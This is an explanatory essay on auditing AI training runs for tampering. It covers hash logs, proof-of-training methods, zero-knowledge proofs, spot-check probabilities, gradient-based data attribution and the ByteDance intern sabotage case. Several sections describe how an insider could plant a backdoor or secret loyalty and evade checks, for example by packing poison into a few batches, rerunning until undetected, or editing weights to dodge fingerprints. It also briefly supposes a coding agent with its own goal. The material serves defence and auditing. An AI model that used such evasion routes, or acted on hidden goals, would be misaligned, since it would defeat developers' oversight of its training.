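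A Merkle tree lets the company show that a particular example belongs to a dataset without revealing the rest of the dataset, which a single hash of the whole dataset can't do. The company hashes each example, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To show that an example belongs to a set of 200,000, it needs to reveal only the 18 hashes that combine with that example's hash to produce the final one.

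The holder of a secret key can digitally sign a file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but it can't show that the key's owner was the one who signed, or that the owner had read the data.

In an append-only log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

entry hash_i = H(entry hash_{i−1}, record_i).

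Editing an old entry changes its hash and breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the edit by recomputing all the later entries, so the company has to keep copies of the latest hash where that person can't reach them, for instance with an outside notary. If an outsider receives the latest hash every night, they can detect changes to last week's entries, even if the chief executive runs the log and made the changes.

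None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If an engineer logs the wrong file during training, the log will preserve the false entry. A finished model is easy to check. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically hashing the weights that customers are using and comparing the result with the hash of the approved checkpoint. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with, and an auditor needs another way to tell whether the logged data produced the logged weights.

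### A test for data the model has just seen

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a problem they call "proof of training data". A trainer gives a verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the verifier has to decide whether that data and code produced those checkpoints. The verifier could rerun the training, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

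A dishonest trainer can invent a training history that ends in the right weights, for example, by declaring a "random" starting point that is already close to the finished model or by crafting examples whose updates push the weights wherever the trainer wants. To block both, Choi and colleagues have the trainer commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

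The trainer might also supply checkpoints that never came from the declared data. To detect them, the verifier can use the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W,

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights, M was usually highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model had trained on the example, and then it faded. If the declared examples show no such peak, the model probably didn't train on them at that point.

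The same effect lets a verifier put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much M rose for each example between two checkpoints and finds the value below which 10 percent of unseen examples fall. Suppose only 2 percent of the declared examples fall below that value. Skipped examples would behave like unseen ones, so about 10 percent of them would fall below it. If the trainer had skipped a fifth of the declared data, the skipped examples alone would account for the full 2 percent, so the trainer skipped at most about a fifth.

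These tests can take as little as 1.3 percent of the compute used for the original training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, because the tests use so little compute, the verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs in only a few examples. The overfitting test also detects missing data much better than added data. An insider who trained on all the declared data, plus a few hundred undeclared examples praising the cloud firm, would probably pass.

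### Repeating one step at a time

An auditor who is present during training can do better. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor, such as a team supervisor, checks a step as soon as the trainer finishes it.

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer updates the whole model on one batch, then reports the batch, the settings and the new weights.
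3. The auditor repeats the update but changes only the last layers.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers, and rejects the step if it exceeds what honest reruns produce.

The shortcut works because the first update to the last layers depends only on the weights at the start of the step, so the auditor can freeze the earlier layers without affecting that update. Over several steps, the frozen layers no longer match those in the original training run, and Seddik and colleagues observed that the comparison became less reliable. Checking a single step was up to three times faster than training it.

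Tests of the method used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer poisoned part of a batch and claimed the whole batch was clean. With 10 percent of the batch poisoned, the distance rose markedly for most of the models. For Llama 3.2, it rose markedly only with 50 percent poisoned, unless the auditor checked a few more layers. When the trainer hid three extra poisoned steps, the distance more than tripled.

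Ten percent is a lot of poison for a real dataset, but it should be compared with the poisoned share of a batch. One undeclared example in a batch of 64 is 1.6 percent of the batch, however large the dataset. That is still well below any share tested in the experiment, so the method might miss an insider who added one example at a time. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer. The method is a poor fit for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them, because LoRA doesn't change the output layer that the auditor would check.

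### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

Both methods require the auditor to see private data and weights, which a company may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a computation followed declared rules without revealing the private inputs.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* how this works for neural networks. The company rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. It commits to the weights and intermediate values by fixing short fingerprints of them that it can't change afterwards. The verifier then tests the equations with random challenges. A matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and a procedure called sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. A company that cheated would have a negligible chance of passing,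 because it couldn't predict the challenges.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LoRA. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset, and a manifest that lists the data sources, filters, sampling method and settings. Each training step then gets a proof that the batch came from the hashed dataset, that the update followed the manifest, and that the step began with the weights the previous step produced. The company can also prove that it respected a quota, such as a maximum number of examples from one source, without revealing which examples it used. It then merges the step proofs into a single proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in under 0.2 seconds.

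Producing the proofs is the slow part. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step but, as Xia and colleagues note, not the model's size. Xia and colleagues give 122 to 249 seconds per step for another system, VeriLoRA, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 14 to 29 days, though several machines could presumably share the work. Proofs would take longer if training changed all the weights, because proving time grows with the number of weights that change.

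The proof also covers a rounded version of the arithmetic, which approximates functions that are hard to express as equations. The rules must therefore allow small errors, and Akgül and colleagues warn that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee.

Some proofs that require less computation make narrower claims that are easy to mistake for proof of a full training history. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method proves only that the released weights reach a claimed value on given evaluation texts. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training took. Because the proof covers only the finished checkpoint, it can't expose a hidden training step. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model's answers to an authorized dataset without proving every training step. Namazi and colleagues describe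 the guarantee as showing that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to that dataset. An auditor looking for tampering still wouldn't know whether the model was exposed to other data.

ZkAudit, a design described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), would suit an investigation better. The developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can submit queries later. For example, an auditor could ask how many examples mention the cloud firm and get a provable answer without reading any of them.

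### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) reduces the work of verification much further by checking only a random sample of steps. A program running alongside training writes a signed entry to an append-only log for every update.

1. Before the update, the program records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
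3. A random draw decides whether to check the step. The draw depends on a hash of everything logged so far, including this update's result, so the trainer can't cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked.
4. If the draw selects the step, the program repeats the update with the declared code and compares the results.

Each entry must begin with the state where the previous one ended, so no one can insert an unlogged step between them. The program also signs each entry with a new key that it never reuses.

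The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick enough to compute at every update. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix of random directions, which leaves far fewer numbers. For example, if a row has two weights, a and b, and the single direction is (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is 0.6a + 0.8b. Changing only one of the weights always changes the fingerprint, but raising a by 0.8 and lowering b by 0.6 leaves it the same, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. With l directions, a change to a row can leave the fingerprint the same only if it alters at least l + 1 of the row's weights. A hidden change therefore has to alter several weights, which makes it easier to find by checking weights at random.

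The log also contains a hash of every short passage in the training data. To check whether a given text was used, an auditor hashes its passages in the same way and searches the log for them. A match shows that the text went into training, and if the log is valid, the absence of a match shows that it didn't. With such a log, the company in the invented case could confirm that the engineer's examples entered the run and check whether a draft that reviewers had rejected did too. But the auditor must already have the text, and a reworded version would not match.

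Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and checked 1 percent of the updates. They detected nearly all data substitutions on the scale that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two processors, their system increased training time by a factor of at most 1.19 and memory by at most 1.11. The processors in that run spent much of their time waiting for each other, so some of the extra work added no training time. Even so, the slowdown was far smaller than a thousandfold.

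The method keeps overhead low by assuming that the trainer can't forge or modify the logging program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines and contains the secret keys. The program's main protection is obfuscation, meaning code that is deliberately hard to read or alter. Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 eight hours to produce a false log that would pass, and it failed. They call this a minimal exercise, and an insider with a team and months to work would be a much harder test. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the obfuscation, but it would be slower.

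The system also doesn't check whether the starting weights were tampered with, so the verifier must have a copy and inspect them. If an earlier insider had given the reference model a dormant loyalty, the log of the latest update would still be valid. Someone could also hide data inside the declared training code, so the system measures that code's size.

### How often random checks catch a false step

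Suppose each step has a probability p of being checked, independently of the others, and a check always exposes a false step. The chance of catching at least one of k false steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| False steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% of steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore likely to catch attacks that need many steps but likely to miss short ones. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If an insider put one such document in each of 250 batches, checking 1 percent of steps would expose the attack about 92 percent of the time. Packing them into four batches of 64 would cut that to about 4 percent. A backdoor taught in only four steps might not last, though, since later training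 might wear it away.

An insider could also repeat the run until one escapes detection. With 100 false steps, a run escapes detection 37 percent of the time, so on average it would take fewer than three attempts to produce a clean log. Liu and Sharma's rules prevent this by registering each attempt and rejecting any run that the trainer aborts. Rejecting aborted runs is necessary, but it could also exclude a large run that crashed for innocent reasons.

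The simple formula overstates what Liu and Sharma have proved. A replay compares the fingerprints of the weights, the full optimizer state and only one randomly chosen weight. Undeclared data would normally change the optimizer's state, so the formula fits that case fairly well. But if someone edits the weights directly in a way that leaves the optimizer's state and the fingerprint unchanged, only the check of the random weight could catch it. If the edit changes 1 percent of the weights, the chance of catching it falls from 1 percent per step to 0.01 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of 500 such edits is only about 5 percent.

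Such edits may not be much use to an attacker. Liu and Sharma searched for them on a model with 100 million weights and couldn't change its behavior on chosen texts much without damaging its predictions on ordinary training text. But they tested one small model, whereas the proof would hold for any model.

### Reinforcement learning needs more evidence

None of these four methods has been shown to work on reinforcement learning, a serious gap because reinforcement learning strongly shapes released models. Choi and colleagues, and Liu and Sharma, ran their experiments on ordinary text prediction. Seddik and colleagues say reinforcement learning remains to be tested. Akgül and colleagues describe an extension to preference pairs, but the answers in those pairs are fixed in advance. Liu and Sharma's system should in principle work for any update whose code is fixed.

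Verifying the updates would not be enough, however, because they depend on answers and scores produced during the run. An insider could raise the score of every answer that names the cloud firm before the scores reach the log, and each update would then be computed correctly from false scores. A complete record must show that the declared model wrote the answers, that the declared reward model scored them, and that the updates used those answers and scores.

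*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs that a score came from a particular reward model. In tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check. The proof also identifies the request, so nobody can attach a genuine score to a different answer. An ordinary proof of the same kind of computation stayed valid after six kinds of substitution like this.

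Proving every score would be impractical. A step with 64 prompts and 16 answers to each has 1,024 scores, which would take about 14 hours to prove even at 50 seconds each. Proving ten scores chosen at random would take about eight minutes but, like any spot check, could miss rare cheating. The provable version of the reward model also agreed with the original on only 93.5 to 99 percent of comparisons between answers.

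Liao and colleagues don't claim to show that a reward model is unbiased. If the new reward model in the invented case had learned to prefer the cloud firm, their proof would still confirm that its scores were genuine.

Proofs that a particular model wrote an answer are improving quickly. Xia and colleagues list one system that proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute on models with up to 270 million weights, and a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. The two aren't directly comparable because the systems use different hardware and security levels. At the vendor's rate, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about 19 seconds.

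### What companies keep, and what outsiders can demand

An auditor can use these methods only if the company set them up before training. Forethought's research note describes three levels of company practice. Under Plan A, the company tracks all training data and prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model or its prompt. Under Plan B, it only prevents swaps, and under Plan C, it does neither reliably. The note's January 2026 guess that the leading companies were at Plan C may be out of date.

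At that level, an attacker has little reason to bother with poisoned data. It could be much easier to fine-tune a copy of the model to be loyal and replace the audited model with that copy. The author considers this purely an information security problem that better auditing techniques can't solve.

Under Plan B, an auditor knows which model to examine but has to rely on the company's account of what went into it, so any control run uses an unverified list. The author thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI could speed up the engineering, but that Plan B is more likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Even Plan A would leave the record incomplete, because tracking the data doesn't establish which code and reward models the company used, or who approved them.

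A law that requires independent audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, can help attribute a shift only as far as it gives auditors access to the right evidence. An auditor would need the original logs and signatures, the hashes that outsiders received at the time, and the right to choose which steps the company replays. The auditor would also need to question the people who approved the changes. Zero-knowledge proofs could make some of these demands easier for the company to accept, since it could answer without handing over its data. But auditors can't examine records the company never made, so a duty to keep records matters at least as much as a duty to submit to audits.

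### What follows from a valid record, and from a missing one

A valid record supports the conclusion that the declared steps, applied to the declared starting weights and data, produced these weights. That conclusion is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Random replay can miss a false step, and with Training Witnesses the conclusion depends entirely on the logging program.

In the invented case, if the record is valid and the approver signed the hash of every input, then nobody added an hour of secret fine-tuning, replaced the example answers after approval or swapped the finished model. The warmth toward the cloud firm must have come from the approved inputs, the starting weights or chance. But the record doesn't show that the approved inputs were harmless, because the engineer's file may already have contained the praise when the approver signed it.

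A missing record doesn't prove tampering, because a full disk or a rushed fix can also leave a gap. A software update can also stop a replay from matching the original run. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, but this doesn't mean they have found it.

A missing record is stronger evidence of tampering when legitimate changes rarely lack one. Suppose half of all tampered changes lack a proper record. At a careless company where one legitimate change in five also lacks one, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and a prior probability of tampering of 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percent) rises to only about 0.25 percent. At a company that records everything automatically and loses the record of one legitimate change in 500, the ratio is 250 and the same prior rises to about 20 percent. A gap is also more suspicious if the only missing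 entry is the approval for the engineer's file than if an outage erased a week of every team's entries, unless the engineer could have caused the outage.

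## Poisoned data inside an approved run, and evidence of intent

Suppose the provenance record in the invented case is complete and valid, and control runs show that the assistant favors the cloud firm only when its training includes the engineer's example answers about business software. The company has then found the dataset that caused the shift, but it still doesn't know which examples were responsible, where they came from, or whether anyone intended this effect.

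To accuse somebody of tampering, an auditor has to trace the behavior to the training examples that caused it, identify who produced those examples, and establish that person's purpose. An auditor who is 80 percent sure at each step, assuming the earlier steps were right, should be only about 51 percent sure of the accusation (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### From the behavior to the examples

Data attribution means estimating which training examples contributed to a given behavior. Many methods for language models use gradients. Training on an example adjusts the weights slightly, in the direction that makes the example's answer more likely. The auditor calculates this update for each example and for the suspect answer, then looks for examples whose updates point in a similar direction to the suspect answer's.

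Let ℓ(z) be the loss on an example z, which measures how badly the model predicts the example's answer. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss grows as that weight rises. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so the update from z is proportional to u(z) = −∇ℓ(z). If s is the suspect answer, an example's score is the cosine of the angle between the two updates:

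score(z) = u(z) · u(s) / (|u(z)| × |u(s)|).

The dot product in the numerator multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and |u| is the length of an update. A score of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Imagine a model with only two weights. The suspect answer praises the cloud firm, and the update that would make it more likely is (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

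| Training example | Update | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the firm to a small business | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Oddly formatted tutorial on hosting | (20, 0) | 60 | 0.60 |
| Bread recipe | (−8, 6) | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends a competitor | (−4, −3) | −24 | −0.96 |

The tutorial has the largest dot product only because the model predicts its odd formatting badly, which makes its update large. Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes that advantage and ranks the recommendation first.

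The cosine is a cheap relative of the influence function, which dates from 1974. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, recount, researchers later applied influence functions to neural networks and by 2023 had scaled them up to large language models. The full version estimates what would happen to a behavior φ if an example counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

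The Hessian, H, describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move. Including it accounts for how the rest of the data would counteract the change. It has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, compared one such approximation with the plain cosine and found it only slightly better.

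An auditor could also search the file for the firm's name, and this takes so little effort that it should probably come first. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which keyword matching sometimes beat influence methods at finding where a model had learned a fact. But a search finds only words the auditor thinks of, and the words that matter may have little to do with the subject. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) scored the individual tokens in flawed training answers that cause emergent misalignment, then trained new models that ignored the highest-scoring tokens. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random tokens changed nothing. In the Llama model, the important tokens seemed to relate more to how confidently the answers made their claims than to the vocabulary of the subject.

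Gradients have a related weakness in that they respond strongly to the form of an answer. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, wrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false, multiple choice and structured data. The updates from two datasets had a cosine of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, when the datasets shared a kind of format but not a subject, and about zero when they contained the same questions in different kinds of format. If the assistant's praise for the cloud firm was a choice between options A and B, the ranking might therefore return other multiple-choice answers and miss an essay that praised the firm.

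Asking for the praise in several formats would help. Kowal and colleagues replace the single suspect answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a whole trait, such as malice or flattery. The auditor still has to name the trait before scoring anything, which *Gradient Atoms* (2026) describes as a practical bottleneck for the usual methods.

### Checking the ranking by retraining

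A score predicts the effect of removing an example, and the auditor can test the prediction with leave-one-out runs.

Paulo and colleagues did this with 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A model trained on all of them gave misaligned answers to about 45 percent of general test questions. The team then removed a fifth of the data in different ways and trained 12 models for each. Random removal barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent.

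The ranking was clearly informative, but a drop of 5 points is small, because the model could learn the same thing from many of the remaining examples. An auditor who removed the top-ranked answers about the cloud firm and saw little change might wrongly clear the engineer's file. The most influential examples also differed from model to model, and scores worked best for the model that had produced them. An auditor who ran the attribution on a smaller stand-in model could therefore flag the wrong examples.

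Tests with planted examples show that the kind of poison can strongly affect how well a method finds it. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed a small set of bad examples into ordinary training data for three models. LESS, which ranks examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients, was generally the best of six existing methods. About 43 to 56 of its top 100 choices were planted examples when the poison was openly harmful, but only 5 to 10 were when it was a backdoor. The team's own method compares the model's internal representation of each prompt, together with the change that would start the answer. At least 98 of its top 100 choices were planted examples in both tests.

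The result is remarkable, but the researchers started from test prompts that set off the backdoor. The model presumably represents prompts with the same trigger in similar ways, which would make the planted examples easier to find. An auditor who has never seen the trigger has no suspect answer to start from.

Results are much worse for broad traits. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on a sample of about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviors that seemed to come from this training, including bold formatting, a liberal lean, friendliness toward the Chinese government's positions, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10 percent of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then the top 25 percent. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than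 removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples paired "valid" with a word like "feeling", yet removing 10 percent of the data didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid.

At least one of their methods worked on a test mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. They used each method to remove half the data. A language model that read and scored every example found 97.3 percent of the bad advice, and retraining on the remaining data eliminated the misalignment. The gradient method found 70.8 percent and reduced misalignment only slightly more than random removal, which found 50.3 percent.

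Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviors were already part of an assistant character in the model, and that almost any chat training would bring it out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviors. Their experiment used a small sample and a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so a full training run might differ. Still, an auditor who investigates a political lean may find that no particular dataset is responsible, even though a ranking method will always put some dataset at the top.

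### From the examples to a source

Once the auditor has a set of suspect examples, the provenance record should show which file they came from, who submitted it and, if the company recorded this, which model wrote each answer. This can reveal a shared source that nobody suspected.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes an example of this. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before preference training but complied with them afterward. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between the old and new answers to the same prompts, then looked for preference pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way. Removing the 30,000 closest matches from the 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78 percent,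 which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst cut the behavior by 84 percent.

Identifying those four models as a source doesn't identify who is responsible. The person who submits a file may have only collected it, perhaps from a public dataset whose authors used somebody else's model. In the invented case, the engineer's name on the file shows only who submitted it. The engineer might have written the answers, asked a model for them or copied them from a colleague.

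Reading the examples may not settle the matter either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that traits can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. An engineer who submitted such data and an approver who read every line of it could both be honest.

Outsiders can trace a behavior change to its training data only if the developer gives them access to that data. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, says Goodfire could trace a similar loss of safety to individual examples because Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected answers.

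### From a source to a purpose

The same data shows that a harmful effect doesn't establish a harmful purpose. Training on Ai2's Dolci dataset, which contains about 260,000 preference pairs, made models more willing to comply with some harmful requests. Yet Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes the dataset's makers as people "trying hard to make the best models possible".

Deliberate tampering is more likely to leave incriminating traces than a loyalty that arises by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about models that hide their goals, points out that an accidental loyalty grows out of the training process itself, whereas an attacker has to interfere with that process by altering data, editing weights, corrupting a feedback signal or subverting an audit. All of these acts pass through an interface that the defenders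 control, so they can leave traces in logs, data, weights and the history of code changes.

In support, the essay cites the auditing game of Marks and colleagues, in which the training data helped auditors find a hidden objective. That game doesn't show that data can reveal who planted an objective or why, because everyone knew another team had planted it on purpose.

The argument seems right about intruders. Someone who breaks into a data store at night leaves a login record with no innocent explanation. The argument is weaker for the engineer in the invented case, whose job was to write and submit example answers. The engineer's file passed through the interface in the normal way, with a change request and a signature, so it left the same traces an honest file would have. To tell the two apart, investigators need evidence of something an honest engineer would have had no reason to do.

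Insiders may also control the logs, and outside copies of the hashes can't expose an entry that was false when it was written. As the essay notes, attackers can learn how defenders look for tampering and adapt to it, so finding no traces is only modest evidence of innocence.

AI agents make intent even harder to establish, because they now write much of the code at AI companies. Suppose the history shows that the engineer's coding agent added the praise for the cloud firm. The engineer may have asked for it, or the agent may have misread a vague instruction or picked up the praise from a document someone else wrote. The agent may even have had a goal of its own. The company can't tell these cases apart using a log that records only the final change. It would also have to keep the instructions, the files the agent read and the agent's own record of its work.

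### An innocent colleague

Someone who wanted to avoid suspicion might try to direct it at somebody else. The engineer who used to work for the cloud firm would be an obvious person to frame, since everyone on the security team already knows about the engineer's apparent motive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that either the engineer or one of 20 colleagues who also had access poisoned the file. The auditor considers all 21 equally likely before checking the file's signature, which turns out to be the engineer's. The chance of finding that signature is 95 percent if the engineer did it and 19 percent if a colleague did, since a colleague might have used the engineer's account or altered the file before the engineer signed it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.19, or 5, which raises the odds that the engineer did it from 1:20 to 5:20, a probability of 20 percent. The engineer is now more likely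 than any single colleague to have done it, but is still probably innocent.

Evidence is much stronger if a colleague couldn't easily have produced it, as with early drafts of the answers on a device that only the engineer used.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of insider sabotage in AI training involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had attacked its AI training. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August because the intern had "maliciously interfered" with training tasks (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. It also said that rumors of millions of dollars in losses and more than 8,000 affected processors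 were "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024, Reuters).

iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) describes an internal notice from November 2024. In it, ByteDance alleged that the former intern, Tian Keyu, had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance had first left the matter to Tian's university. According to TechNode, Tian repeatedly denied involvement, and the company then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. People inside the company told iFeng that Tian had also blamed another intern and reported the rumors to the police.

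iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Bloomberg saw a ruling ordering Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all pay from the internship. An appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

In a podcast interview that month, quoted by Yang (2026) in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, Tian admitted stopping another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days. Tian said this was a response to that intern's habit of shutting down other people's work. Tian rejected the word "poisoning" and denied that the interference had lasted two months, but accepted the court's award.

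Former colleagues then published a very different account, in which unexplained training failures began in March 2024, the same code worked only some of the time, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for the cause until a breakthrough on July 30. iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) stresses that these are one side's allegations, which the original evidence and the courts would have to settle. Tian had not publicly answered them by October 15, according to Huxiu.

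Both sides agree that Tian deliberately interfered with a colleague's training runs. They disagree about how long the interference lasted, how many projects it affected and why Tian did it. The reported finding of breach of contract doesn't resolve those disputes, so an auditor who cited the case as proof of a months-long campaign would be treating an allegation as a finding.

The case was also easier to notice than a secret loyalty would be, because people look for a reason when training keeps failing. Even so, if the colleagues' account is right, it took more than four months for suspicion to fall on one person, because failures are common in large training runs. If poisoned data produced a working, popular assistant, people might have no reason to investigate.

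### Evidence that bears on intent

Bypassing review suggests that someone expected a refusal, but people also skip reviews because they are in a hurry. An approved run went through review, so the wording of the change request matters more. A request that lists eight topics and omits only the cloud firm is more suspicious than one that describes the whole file as "miscellaneous business data", which an honest but lazy author could easily write. The selective list suggests that the author knew which topic to leave out.

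Altered logs are usually stronger evidence of intent, since few legitimate tasks require changing an old entry. The strength of this evidence depends on who could have changed the logs and whether the change affected only the suspect file. Removing the engineer's name suggests that the engineer or a friend made the change, while adding it suggests that someone is framing the engineer.

A false explanation shows that a person had something to hide, but what they hid may be less serious than the accusation. In the ByteDance case, Tian has now admitted some interference. If the company's account of the earlier denials is accurate, those denials were false, but they would be consistent with either five stopped programs or a campaign of several months. Explanations are most useful when investigators can check them. The essay on secret loyalties describes a hypothetical employee who says that transcripts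 from an authorized experiment with a disloyal model must have leaked into the training data. The auditor could check whether such an experiment existed, whether its files match the suspect ones, and who copied them. According to the essay, the excuse would probably fail these checks.

Benefit to one party is the easiest evidence of intent to find, but often the weakest. A model is less likely to favor a mid-sized cloud firm by accident than its own maker, so a preference for the firm deserves an explanation. But the firm would gain from the preference even if it knew nothing about it, as would any employee who owned its shares. A payment from the firm to the engineer shortly before the file appeared would be much stronger evidence, if the engineer had no other reason to receive it.
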